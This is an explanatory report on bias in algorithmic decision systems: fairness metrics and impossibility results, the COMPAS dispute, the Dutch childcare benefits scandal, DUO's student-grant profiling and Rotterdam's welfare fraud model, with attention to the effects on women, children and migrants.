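# Bias and discrimination by AI systems against women, children, migrants and refugees: evidence and remedies

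## What counts as discrimination by an AI system, and how it is measured

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer system makes or shapes a decision that treats some people worse, without justification, because of a trait such as sex, age or ethnic origin. The systems range from fixed scoring rules to artificial intelligence (AI), and most of the AI is machine learning, which is software that works out its own rules from past examples. Public bodies and companies use such systems to pick benefit claims for a fraud check, sort visa applications, rank job applicants, estimate a young asylum seeker's age from a photograph and advise social workers on which families to visit. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) names nine European countries whose welfare authorities were testing or rolling out such systems. The full extent of their use is hard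 to establish because many authorities do not publish which systems they use.

Women, children, migrants and refugees are exposed to discrimination by AI systems for practical reasons. Historical data reflect women's lower pay. Many data sets include few children, and children can seldom contest a decision themselves. Migrants and refugees depend on public offices for permits, benefits and housing, and the records held on them are often short. Xenidis cites a prototype at the Austrian employment agency that predicted jobseekers' prospects to help case workers allocate support. Researchers found that it disadvantaged single mothers and jobseekers with a migration background, among others.

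Most scoring systems share one design. Developers collect past cases, each with inputs (such as age, household and earlier contact with the office) and a recorded outcome, called the training label (such as "this claim contained an error"). The model finds the combinations of inputs that went with that outcome and uses them to give each new person a risk score. The organisation then sets a threshold and checks or visits everyone who scores above it.

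### Biased output, unequal accuracy and unequal decisions

People use "bias" to mean several different problems, and evidence of one does not establish another. A chatbot that writes every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man produces biased output because the text repeats a stereotype, even though nobody has lost a job or a benefit through it. A speech recogniser that makes more errors with foreign-accented speakers than with native speakers has unequal accuracy. Decisions are unequal when refusals, investigations or detentions fall more heavily on one group.

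Unequal accuracy often leads to unequal decisions, as when a misheard caller fails a telephone identity check. But decisions can also be unequal when accuracy is equal by some measures. A fraud model's flags can be correct equally often for two groups, and the model can find the same share of fraud in both, while innocent members of one group are still twice as likely to be investigated.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

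A landlord who turns away a tenant because she is Somali discriminates directly. Under the United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010*, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic. The Act lists nine, including age, disability, race, religion or belief, pregnancy and maternity, and sex.

Suppose a shop requires all its staff to work until ten at night. If more women than men have to be at home with children, the rule puts women at a disadvantage even though it applies to everyone. Unless the shop can justify the rule, it is indirect discrimination (disparate impact, in US law). Acas, a UK public body that advises on workplace matters, notes that an employer may discriminate in this way without intending to.

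To justify its rule in the UK, the shop would have to show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, similarly requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. Stopping benefit fraud is plainly a legitimate aim, so arguments about a fraud model tend to be about proportionality: how many errors it finds, how many innocent people it troubles, and whether a less harmful method would have worked as well. EU law has no such open-ended defence for direct discrimination, only a closed list of exceptions. UK law makes an exception for age, allowing an organisation to justify direct discrimination if the treatment is proportionate.

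Proxies make it harder to tell direct discrimination from indirect. If a model takes ethnic origin as an input and raises some people's scores because of it, that is direct discrimination. If the developers delete that input, the model may still use postcode or language skill, which carry much of the same information. Xenidis expects judges to treat most proxy discrimination as indirect, except where the proxy is "inextricably" linked to the protected trait. Organisations have a wider defence against claims of indirect discrimination than against claims of direct discrimination.

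There is also a large gap in the protection for migrants. The UK statute counts nationality as part of race, but the EU directive expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality and does not cover the rules on entry and residence. The European Convention on Human Rights has an open list of grounds that ends in "other status". The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026), the latest official European statement on AI and equality, explicitly names migrant and refugee status, but a recommendation does not bind governments as a treaty does.

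An AI system may treat women as a whole and migrants as a whole tolerably well and still treat migrant women badly. Lawyers and researchers call this kind of bias, against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once, intersectional bias. The section of the *Equality Act 2010* on combined discrimination was still not in force in April 2026. According to Xenidis, the EU's anti-discrimination directives do not fully recognise the problem, apart from a 2023 directive on pay transparency.

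The EU directive allows national law to let courts accept statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. Xenidis reports that courts sometimes make this presumption hard to establish, and that many people never learn that a system scored them.

In 2022 Denmark's Board of Equal Treatment examined a profiling tool that the national employment agency used to estimate newly unemployed people's risk of long-term unemployment. The tool used "non-Western origin" as an input, but the board found no unlawful discrimination. *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), a statement by the Danish Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd), cites the case as a sign that a system can be lawful without being ethically sound.

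### How bias enters

In *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems*, Bartoletti and Xenidis (2023) argue that biased data only partly explain discrimination by AI systems, contrary to a common view. They draw on a taxonomy by the computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag, which covers a system from data collection to daily use.

If a group is underrepresented in the training data, the model has little from which to learn that group's patterns. If the test data have the same gap, testing can miss the resulting errors. Labels can reflect past suspicion rather than actual wrongdoing. Where investigators mainly checked migrants' claims, most recorded errors will be migrants' errors, even if other claimants made errors just as often. When a protected trait is left out of the data, other variables can act as proxies for it, as postcode can for ethnic origin and occupation for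 sex.

People choose the threshold score above which a system flags someone. Lowering it catches more true cases but also wrongly flags more people, and this extra burden rarely falls evenly across groups. Organisations also use systems in new settings, for instance by applying a model built on adults' records to teenagers. A system's decisions also shape the data used to retrain it. If high scores send inspectors mainly to one neighbourhood, they will find errors mainly there, and retraining the model on those findings will raise the neighbourhood's scores further.

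Human review of an AI system's output does not reliably prevent discrimination. Bartoletti and Xenidis describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. They also cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people interpreted similar risk scores more leniently for white defendants than for black ones.

### Counting errors

Almost every measure of fairness starts from a table called the confusion matrix, which sorts people by what the model predicted and by what was true. For a model that flags benefit claims it looks like this:

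| | Model flags the claim | Model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is incorrect | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Claim is correct | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

A hypothetical benefits office has two groups of 1,000 claimants each. In group A 200 claims are incorrect and in group B 100, so the base rates are 20% and 10%. The model flags 60% of the incorrect claims in each group, and 60% of its flags in each group are correct. In group A it therefore flags 120 incorrect claims. Since those are 60% of its flags, it flags 200 people in total, 80 of them wrongly.

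| | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | TP | 120 | 60 |
| False negatives | FN | 80 | 40 |
| False positives | FP | 80 | 40 |
| True negatives | TN | 720 | 860 |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 20% | 10% |
| Share of true cases found (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 4.4% |
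| False positive share | FP / everyone | 8% | 4% |

Statistical parity holds when the same share of each group is flagged. It fails here, because 20% of one group is flagged and 10% of the other. It is easy to compute because it doesn't require knowing whether the flags were correct. New York City's hiring law uses a version of it called the impact ratio. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to jobs and university places but hard to defend for predictions of crime, where the groups may offend at different rates.

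The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants whom the model flags. In group A the model flags 80 of the 800 honest claimants, or 10%; in group B it flags 40 of 900, or 4.4%. An honest claimant in group A is therefore more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group B. The false positive share divides the same 80 and 40 people by the whole group, which gives 8% and 4%. The two figures are easy to confuse, and the gap between them widens as the base rate rises, because honest claimants then make up less of the group.

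Precision is the share of flagged people whom the model flagged correctly. It matters most to the investigator who opens the file, because if precision differs between groups, a flag is more likely to be correct for people in one group than in another.

An agency can usually calculate its precision because it investigates the claims it flags. The false positive rate is much harder to obtain because the agency also needs to know how many unflagged claims were correct, which it can learn only by checking a random sample of them. Without that sample, it may report good precision for every group and still not know whether honest claimants are flagged more often in some groups than in others.

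Chouldechova shows how a gap in false positive rates leads to a gap in harm. If a flag brings a fixed penalty, the difference in average penalty between innocent people in two groups equals the penalty times the difference in their false positive rates. Suppose the invented office stops payments for 30 days while it investigates. Honest claimants in group A then lose three days of payments on average, and those in group B lose about 1.3 days. If a flag instead brought help, such as extra support for a jobseeker, the people harmed would be those the model missed, so the comparison would be between false negative rates.

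A counterfactual test works on single records. The tester takes a record, changes one trait and leaves everything else as it was, then compares the outputs:

difference = score(record, sex = woman) − score(record, sex = man)

Any difference shows that the trait itself affects the score, which is close to the legal idea of direct discrimination. The test is poor at detecting proxies. A model that never receives a person's sex as an input will pass, even if it uses part-time work and career breaks as proxies for sex. Detecting indirect discrimination requires the group measures.

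### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The invented model found the same share of incorrect claims in both groups and was right equally often, yet its false positive rates were far apart. No programming mistake caused this. Write p for the base rate and N for the size of a group. The group has p × N incorrect claims, of which the model finds the share TPR, so

TP = TPR × p × N

Precision is TP / (TP + FP), which one can turn round to give the number of wrong flags:

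FP = TP × (1 − precision) / precision

The false positive rate divides FP by the number of correct claims, (1 − p) × N. When one puts the pieces together, N cancels:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 10% for group A and 0.111 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 4.4% for group B. Chouldechova published the identity in 2017 and used it to show that if two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model's flags are never wrong or it finds none of the true cases.

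The office could try to protect honest claimants in group A by lowering their false positive rate to 4.4%. If precision stayed at 60%, the model would then find only 27% of the incorrect claims in group A, compared with 60% in group B. To keep finding 60% in group A, it would need a precision of 77% there, so a flag would be stronger evidence against a member of A than against a member of B. Statistical parity would not remove the disparity either. If the office flagged 150 people in each group and still found 60% of the incorrect claims, it would wrongly flag 30 honest people in group A and 90 in group B, putting group B at a disadvantage instead. Amsterdam's developers encountered this trade-off in real data when they tried to build a fair welfare model.

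*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. The result concerns three conditions. Calibration means that within each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30%, for example, turn out to have the outcome. The two balance conditions require both groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and the same average score among people who do not.

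A few lines of algebra show the conflict. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, and therefore

y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be the same too. The only other possibility is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The same limit applies to a panel of human experts who assign risk scores, because the proof does not depend on a computer producing them.

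The result rules out equality on every measure at once, but it is no excuse for harm that can still be reduced. If the invented model's precision rose to 90% in both groups, it would wrongly flag about 13 honest people in group A and 7 in group B, down from 80 and 40. The ratio between the two false positive rates would stay at 2.25, but far fewer people would be harmed. The result also takes the base rates as given, and these can be challenged if they come from biased labels. Somebody still has to choose which measures to equalise and defend that choice. Dataetisk Råd warns that correcting one form of bias can strengthen another, and wants authorities to know which forms they are accepting when they adopt a system.

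### The COMPAS dispute

The debate began with COMPAS, a criminal risk score made by the US company Northpointe. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending, using their answers to a questionnaire. In Broward County, Florida, officials used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people from the county and checked who faced new charges within two years. *Machine Bias*, their investigation for the newsroom ProPublica, concluded that the score was biased against black defendants.

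ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score of 5 or more as a flag. It reports that COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend (45%) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23%). COMPAS made the opposite error more often for white defendants, giving low scores to 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of black reoffenders.

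Northpointe replied that its score was fair because flagged defendants were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. In ProPublica's own figures, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, known as precision, was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and Chouldechova pointed out that when these rates are so far apart, a score with equal precision must have unequal error rates. Some critics had objected that ProPublica set the threshold too low, but she also found a considerable imbalance in error rates at a cut-off of 7.

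Unequal base rates explain only part of the gap. Putting ProPublica's counts into the identity gives a false positive rate for black defendants 1.9 times that for white defendants. The base rates contribute a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones, which contributes another factor of 1.38, while its slightly higher precision for black defendants reduces the ratio by a factor of 0.85. A different threshold for each group could have changed the last two factors, but this would have meant treating defendants with equal scores differently.

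The data also had faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its data set, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted the precision figures but barely changed the false positive rates, so it did not undermine the original complaint. A more serious problem is that "reoffending" in these data means a new arrest or charge. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and no calculation on these records alone can determine how large that part is.

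The argument over race overshadowed ProPublica's finding about women. Of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men, so the same label overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate assessment for women, but Broward County did not use it. That assessment might have made the scores more accurate, but it could then have failed a counterfactual test on sex, which checks whether changing "man" to "woman" on an otherwise identical record changes the score.

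## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: nationality as a sign of risk

In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because the tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The authority had used a machine-learning model to choose some of the claims it checked, and for years the model treated not being Dutch as a sign of risk. Harsh repayment rules and officials' own suspicions also caused much of the harm.

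Childcare benefit covers between a third and 96% of a family's childcare costs, and the poorest families get the highest percentage. About 583,000 households receive it. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards, so parents often have to repay some of it. Advance payment also leaves the system open to abuse. From 2011 politicians pressed for stricter control, and the pressure grew in 2013 when it emerged that a gang had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

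### How the model chose claims

The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reconstructed the benefits office's "risk classification model" from internal documents and staff interviews. According to its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the office began using the model in 2013. The office trained it on examples of correct and incorrect claims and kept adding new ones. Training produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare centre. The model converted the total into a risk score between 0 and 1.

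Each month the model scored all new claims and changes to claims, and staff manually checked the 100 with the highest scores. The office also said that, in principle, staff checked every claim that scored above 0.8. They could not see which indicators had produced the score. A check could delay payment, and the parent usually received a letter asking for documents.

One indicator was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. The head of the benefits office told the regulator that lacking it raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. The indicator appears in the scorecards from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. The model counted a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch, and it did not distinguish one foreign nationality from another. The office removed the indicator after retraining showed that it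 no longer helped to predict incorrect claims.

The magazine site LINDA.nl reported that the finance ministry had admitted the model also used low income as an indicator, with varying cut-offs, from at least March 2016. A higher income lowered the score. One version also used whether the office had previously cut the claimant's benefit to zero, so an earlier sanction could count towards a new check.

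*Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official analysis, shows the combined effect by comparing the claimants the model selected with other claimants. Of those selected, 77% had no partner, against 14% of the comparison group. Their average social assistance payment was €1,172, against €123. Most single parents are mothers, so the selection probably fell heavily on women even if sex did not drive it. These figures show a large departure from statistical parity, but not how often the model was wrong about single parents.

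### The price of a small mistake

The model only selected claims for staff to review. What happened next depended on the law and the people applying it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authority could reclaim all the benefit already paid and stop future payments because of a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution. Officials could label parents fraudsters even for minor errors. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

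Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €15,000 a year. The poorer one receives 96%, or €14,400, and must pay the remaining €600. The richer one receives a third, or €5,000. If both fail to pay part of their own share and the office reclaims everything, the poorer family owes almost three times as much. So the rule cost poor families the most, even when the same error had brought both families to the office's attention.

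According to Amnesty International, parents whom the office had labelled fraudsters also lost the right to repay these debts in instalments if they owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year, because the office then automatically assumed intent or gross negligence. Parents with several children in day care could easily reach the €10,000 threshold. The office also had to show that its new anti-fraud methods paid for themselves, which gave it a reason to recover as much money as possible.

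The 2005 law on income-related benefits had no hardship clause, and for years the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld demands for full repayment. This continued until October 2019, when it ruled that the tax authority could consider whether a demand was proportionate in the individual case.

### What investigators found about nationality

The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began its inquiry after a tip in April 2017, according to its later decision on sanctions. That July, the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select claimants for extra checks. Almost two years later, the head of the benefits office admitted that this reply had been incorrect or incomplete. Outsiders had little chance of finding the problem when even the regulator did not get a full and accurate answer.

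Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. The EU's race equality directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, so the regulator relied on data protection law, which requires personal data to be processed fairly. It held that processing cannot be fair if it breaches the ban on discrimination in human rights treaties and the Dutch constitution.

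It reasoned that Dutch and non-Dutch claimants were in comparable situations, but that the model treated them differently and put non-Dutch claimants at a disadvantage by making a manual check more likely. The tax authority therefore had to justify the distinction, and it failed to do so. Preventing incorrect payments was part of its job, but nationality alone doesn't determine whether someone is entitled to childcare benefit, since a foreign parent who lives in the Netherlands lawfully can qualify. The tax authority could have used an indicator of whether the claimant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or the holder of a valid residence permit. This would have been more relevant to entitlement and less harmful.

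The regulator did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. It could not establish that the office had meant to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or that its use of nationality had foreseeably led to this. Amnesty International disagrees and calls the model racial profiling. It points out that European courts treat common nationality as an element of ethnicity, and it believes the indicator suggests that the model's designers expected foreigners to be less honest. The Dutch government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That defence is weak because the answer to the citizenship question changed the score.

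The evidence that the model discriminated by race is mixed. The nationality indicator put a German and a Ghanaian in the same category and gave no extra points to a Dutch citizen of Caribbean descent, so it can't explain why Dutch parents with a migration background were also affected. But indirect discrimination does not require intent, and other indicators may have acted as proxies. A government analysis in April 2022 found that an indicator called "leeftijd-BSN" (literally "age citizen service number") also had a discriminatory effect. The group selected for checks often included people who were single, had a low income and were not Dutch.

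The evidence against officials is stronger. From 2013 they routinely requested the nationalities of people linked to a fraud tip, because they thought a group of similar people might point to organised abuse. After one tip about false tax deductions by 120 to 150 people led to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, the benefits office retrieved data on all 6,047 Ghanaian claimants of childcare benefit. In its own summary, the office reported no clear link between nationality and abuse. In another case, two suspicious citizen service numbers led to a search of all 363 Bulgarian claimants. The regulator found no evidence that nationality had ever been useful in these investigations. The office stopped basing them on nationality data in June 2019. Amnesty adds that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

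### How much harm the model did

How much of the harm the model caused is still disputed. Amnesty International, its strongest critic, calls it a small but important part of the scandal. The model was probably not the main way parents came under suspicion. Wrongful accusations go back to 2005, eight years before the model was introduced. If staff checked 100 claims a month from 2013 until the office stopped using the model in July 2020, they would have checked at most about 9,000, unless many more claims scored above 0.8, and some of those checks must have ended without an accusation.

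Many parents came under suspicion through their childcare provider rather than the risk model. In the best-known case, an anti-fraud team investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven after a tip from the local government. It found no evidence of fraud, yet in April 2014 the tax authority classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters. Officials had selected these parents, almost all of whom had dual nationality, a characteristic the model did not use.

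Staff also used the risk scores outside the monthly checks. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) examined this wider use for the government. In three preliminary inquiries into suspected groups, the scores helped staff decide to open a full investigation. There were only three such cases, but one investigation could affect many families.

A parent whom the model selected for a check partly because she was not Dutch suffered discrimination even if the check found nothing. If it found a missing signature, she owed thousands of euros under the repayment rule. Removing nationality from the model would have ended this discrimination, but the repayment rule would still have applied to everyone whom staff checked.

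### Families, children and compensation

The exact number of parents wrongly accused by the tax authority is unknown. When the government fell, the usual estimate was about 26,000 between 2005 and 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives a figure of nearly 35,000 over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. This figure is higher despite covering a shorter period, likely because it was counted later, after more parents had come forward. By mid-2021, 42,000 had reported themselves as victims, but not everyone who applies for redress turns out to have been wrongly accused.

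Families fell into debt, lost jobs and homes, and in some cases broke up. About 70,000 children had received or been promised compensation by June 2021. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, counted 1,115 children of affected parents who went into care outside the home between 2015 and 2020. In 2022 it compared affected families with similar families and found no indication that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. Because this result is an average, it cannot rule out that debt or eviction was the deciding factor in particular families.

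A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered unprecedented injustice, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The cabinet acknowledged that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality. The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, the trade magazine Computable reported. In a letter to parliament, the state secretary for finance reaffirmed that the government accepted the regulator's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

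The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000, and more to those with greater losses. By mid-2021 it had paid 19,000 parents. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered no specific redress for discrimination by the model. Assessing individual losses was also extremely slow. In January 2025 an emergency committee estimated that the existing approach would take another 15 to 20 years, although the government was aiming for 2027. The committee also found government agencies unsuited to setting compensation and recommended giving most of the work to a private foundation.

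Compensation was still unfinished in 2026. The state secretary in charge of it, Sandra Palmen, had been a lawyer at the tax authority. In a 2017 internal memo, she called the authority's conduct reprehensible and recommended compensating the parents, but her superiors ignored the memo.

### Student grants: the same effect without nationality

Dutch authorities continued to use risk profiles after the scandal broke. Rotterdam scored welfare recipients, and DUO, the agency that pays student grants, looked for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from their parents but still lived with them. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, published in November 2024, examines the profile that DUO used from 2012 to 2023.

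The profile had only three indicators: type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Distance was an obvious choice because a student registered a few streets from the family home may well still live there. DUO's developers relied on "experiences" and "common sense" to choose the indicators, and the agency never evaluated whether the profile worked or whom it affected. Vocational students automatically received a higher risk score than students in higher education.

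All three indicators correlated with migration background, although neither nationality nor ethnic origin was among them. Students with a non-European migration background were disproportionately likely to fall into the high-risk categories. DUO staff then chose whom to investigate, using further criteria such as whether a student lived alone and how much floor space each resident had. This selection probably widened the gap. Investigators made unannounced home visits and questioned neighbours, and DUO could reclaim the extra grant and impose a fine.

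The profile would have passed a counterfactual test on origin, because changing only a student's origin would not have changed the result. Only a comparison of outcomes between groups could reveal the disparity. DUO had no such comparison when its own employees and students' lawyers raised concerns, and it did not properly investigate them. The education minister suspended the system in June 2023, after journalists reported possible discrimination, and commissioned outside research that confirmed the discrimination.

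Redress then came much faster than in the childcare case. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. In October a district court annulled a decision against one student because DUO had used a discriminatory profile to select that student. In November the minister announced that DUO would reverse every decision resulting from the system and repay the students.

The government agreed to repay students without proof that each was innocent, accepting that some may really have been living with their parents. Repayment was also simpler because DUO had records of what it had reclaimed, whereas the childcare scheme had to put a price on lost homes and broken families. Amnesty International welcomed the quick response but criticised the minister's plan to bring back risk-based checks, calling instead for a general prohibition with narrow exceptions. A later report by Amnesty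 International (2026) sets out scientific and legal arguments for contesting such systems.

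## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam and Sweden: mothers and migrants flagged more often

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The model had 315 indicators, compared with three in DUO's student profile, and took into account sex, age, language skills and case workers' opinions. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to investigate over a benefit for the care of sick children.

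Journalists at one investigative newsroom tested both models. In Rotterdam they had the model, so they could show what raised a person's score, but they could not measure how often the score was wrong because they did not have the results of the investigations. In Sweden they had the results and could count the errors, but they could not explain them without access to the model.

### How Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients

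The newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared the code behind its model. Faced with possible court action, the city later released the working model. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds but sent charts of each input, and accidentally included actual records, without names or postcodes, in the file behind the charts. The records did not include the training labels.

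Rotterdam built the model with the consulting firm Accenture. Dozens of inputs recorded appointments and other contact with the welfare office. Others covered the length of a welfare recipient's last relationship, whether they played sports, and case workers' impressions of their appearance or ability to persuade others.

The training examples were people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". Someone who had forgotten to report a change got the same label as someone who had lied. The model therefore learned to predict whether an investigator would find a violation, and violations include much more than deliberate fraud.

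Rotterdam's model is a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 small decision trees. Each tree sorts people by up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and gives each person a number that raises or lowers their risk score. The software builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model then adds up each person's 500 numbers and scales the total to a risk score between 0 and 1.

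The later questions in a tree depend on the earlier answers, so the same trait can affect two people's scores very differently. Having children might raise a woman's score a lot and a man's hardly at all. The journalists had to run the model to learn its effects because a list of inputs would not have revealed them.

Rotterdam ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients by score and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores. It did not necessarily investigate the same people two years in a row, so anyone in the top 10% was likely to face a check. Lighthouse Reports used the top 10% as the threshold for its tests, as did the city's own evaluation code.

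Some of the people selected only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of the benefit. Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two, had done nothing wrong, but repeated investigations harmed her health.

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks found violations in about 21% of cases. If the evaluation meant that the model found violations 1.5 times as often as random checks did, about 32% of the people it flagged had one. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the performance data for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the city's figure supports. But at that rate, the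 city would investigate about two households without a violation for every one with a violation, which is difficult to defend as proportionate, especially when the violation may be an honest mistake.

### Changing one trait at a time

The journalists first compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as women and men. They then ran a counterfactual test on nearly 13,000 records. They made two copies of the data, one recording everyone as a man and the other recording everyone as a woman, left everything else unchanged, and ran both through the model. Any difference between a person's two scores was due only to the recorded sex.

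Some inputs had to change together. For example, a person recorded as a parent must have at least one child. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 such rules. It also repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones, in case the results depended on the model's training data.

The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag a woman as a man. Changing only the recorded sex from male to female raised the average score by almost 0.02, but real women scored only 0.01 higher than real men. Other traits more common among women, perhaps better Dutch, must have offset part of this increase. In the artificial records they offset all of it, so the model flagged men slightly more often overall, even though it still gave the same person a higher score when recorded as a woman. Comparing the two groups would not have revealed that effect. For DUO's student profile, only a group comparison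 revealed the disparity, so auditors need both to compare groups and to test the effect of changing a single trait.

About 20 inputs concerned language. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. Language was the strongest proxy for ethnic origin they could find among the inputs. It was an imperfect proxy, because the model flagged people recorded as Turkish speakers less often than average and, as the city pointed out, some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. But the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language indirect discrimination on grounds of origin, and Rotterdam itself later concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

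Parents were about 1.7 times as common among the people flagged as in the data as a whole. Most of this came from traits that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the share flagged was only 1.09 times the normal level. Age had a much larger effect, with the youngest people scoring highest. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, more than five times the effect of sex.

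The journalists also changed many traits at once to build profiles of people like those they had interviewed. The model was almost three times as likely to flag a mother with money problems as a man with the opposite traits, and more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man. When the journalists gave every record the migrant mother's traits, more than 26% crossed the threshold.

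The migrant mother's profile combined two earlier ones, a mother with money problems and a migrant with poor Dutch in shared housing, so the fivefold gap reflects more than sex, motherhood and origin. Some of the altered records may also describe people who hardly exist, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. Even so, a council that looked only at sex would have found a gap of 25% and missed the much larger gap for the women who were worst off.

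### Faults in the training data

The training data included only 52 people under 27. This group makes up 6.9% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative data set of the same size would have included about 880. Age was nonetheless by far the most influential input, so the model relied heavily on it to score the youngest recipients despite having little data on them.

The training data also contained too many violations. About half the people in it were labelled "fraud", compared with about 21% in a random sample. This may have inflated some groups' scores more than others', which would have moved those groups up the city's ranking. Inflating everyone's score equally would have mattered little, because the city used the scores only to rank people.

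That could easily happen, because people were selected for the data in different ways. The city chose some at random, but others came from anonymous tip-offs or from themed investigations, which might cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Suppose 20% of both women and men have broken the rules, but tip-offs are right 60% of the time. If 800 of 1,000 women in the data came from tip-offs and the rest from random checks, 520 of them would be labelled as fraud. If only 200 of 1,000 men came from tip-offs, 280 would be. The model would learn to rate women as nearly twice as risky as men, although the true rates are the same.

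Lighthouse Reports could not establish which groups this affected in Rotterdam. The city confirmed that its training data included cases from the random sample, the themed investigations and the model's own selections, and it retrained the model every year. Any group that the model selected too often would therefore also have been overrepresented in the next year's training data.

Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were overrepresented among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. It said similar internal assessments had later found bias that it could not remove. The city changed the selection of inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021, and concluded that such a model could never be completely free of bias.

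### What the Rotterdam tests could not settle

Rotterdam could have answered that migrant mothers do have more violations. Welfare recipients must report changes in their household and finances. A recipient with an unsettled home life and poor reading skills in Dutch has more changes to report and is more likely to miss a letter about them. If 30% of migrant mothers and 10% of single Dutch men had a violation, even a perfect model would flag the mothers three times as often.

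Without the labels, the journalists could not calculate precision or false positive rates for any group. Even with them, a fair comparison would have needed outcomes for people chosen at random, because tip-offs and themed investigations had influenced who was labelled. The city had such a sample but did not release results by group.

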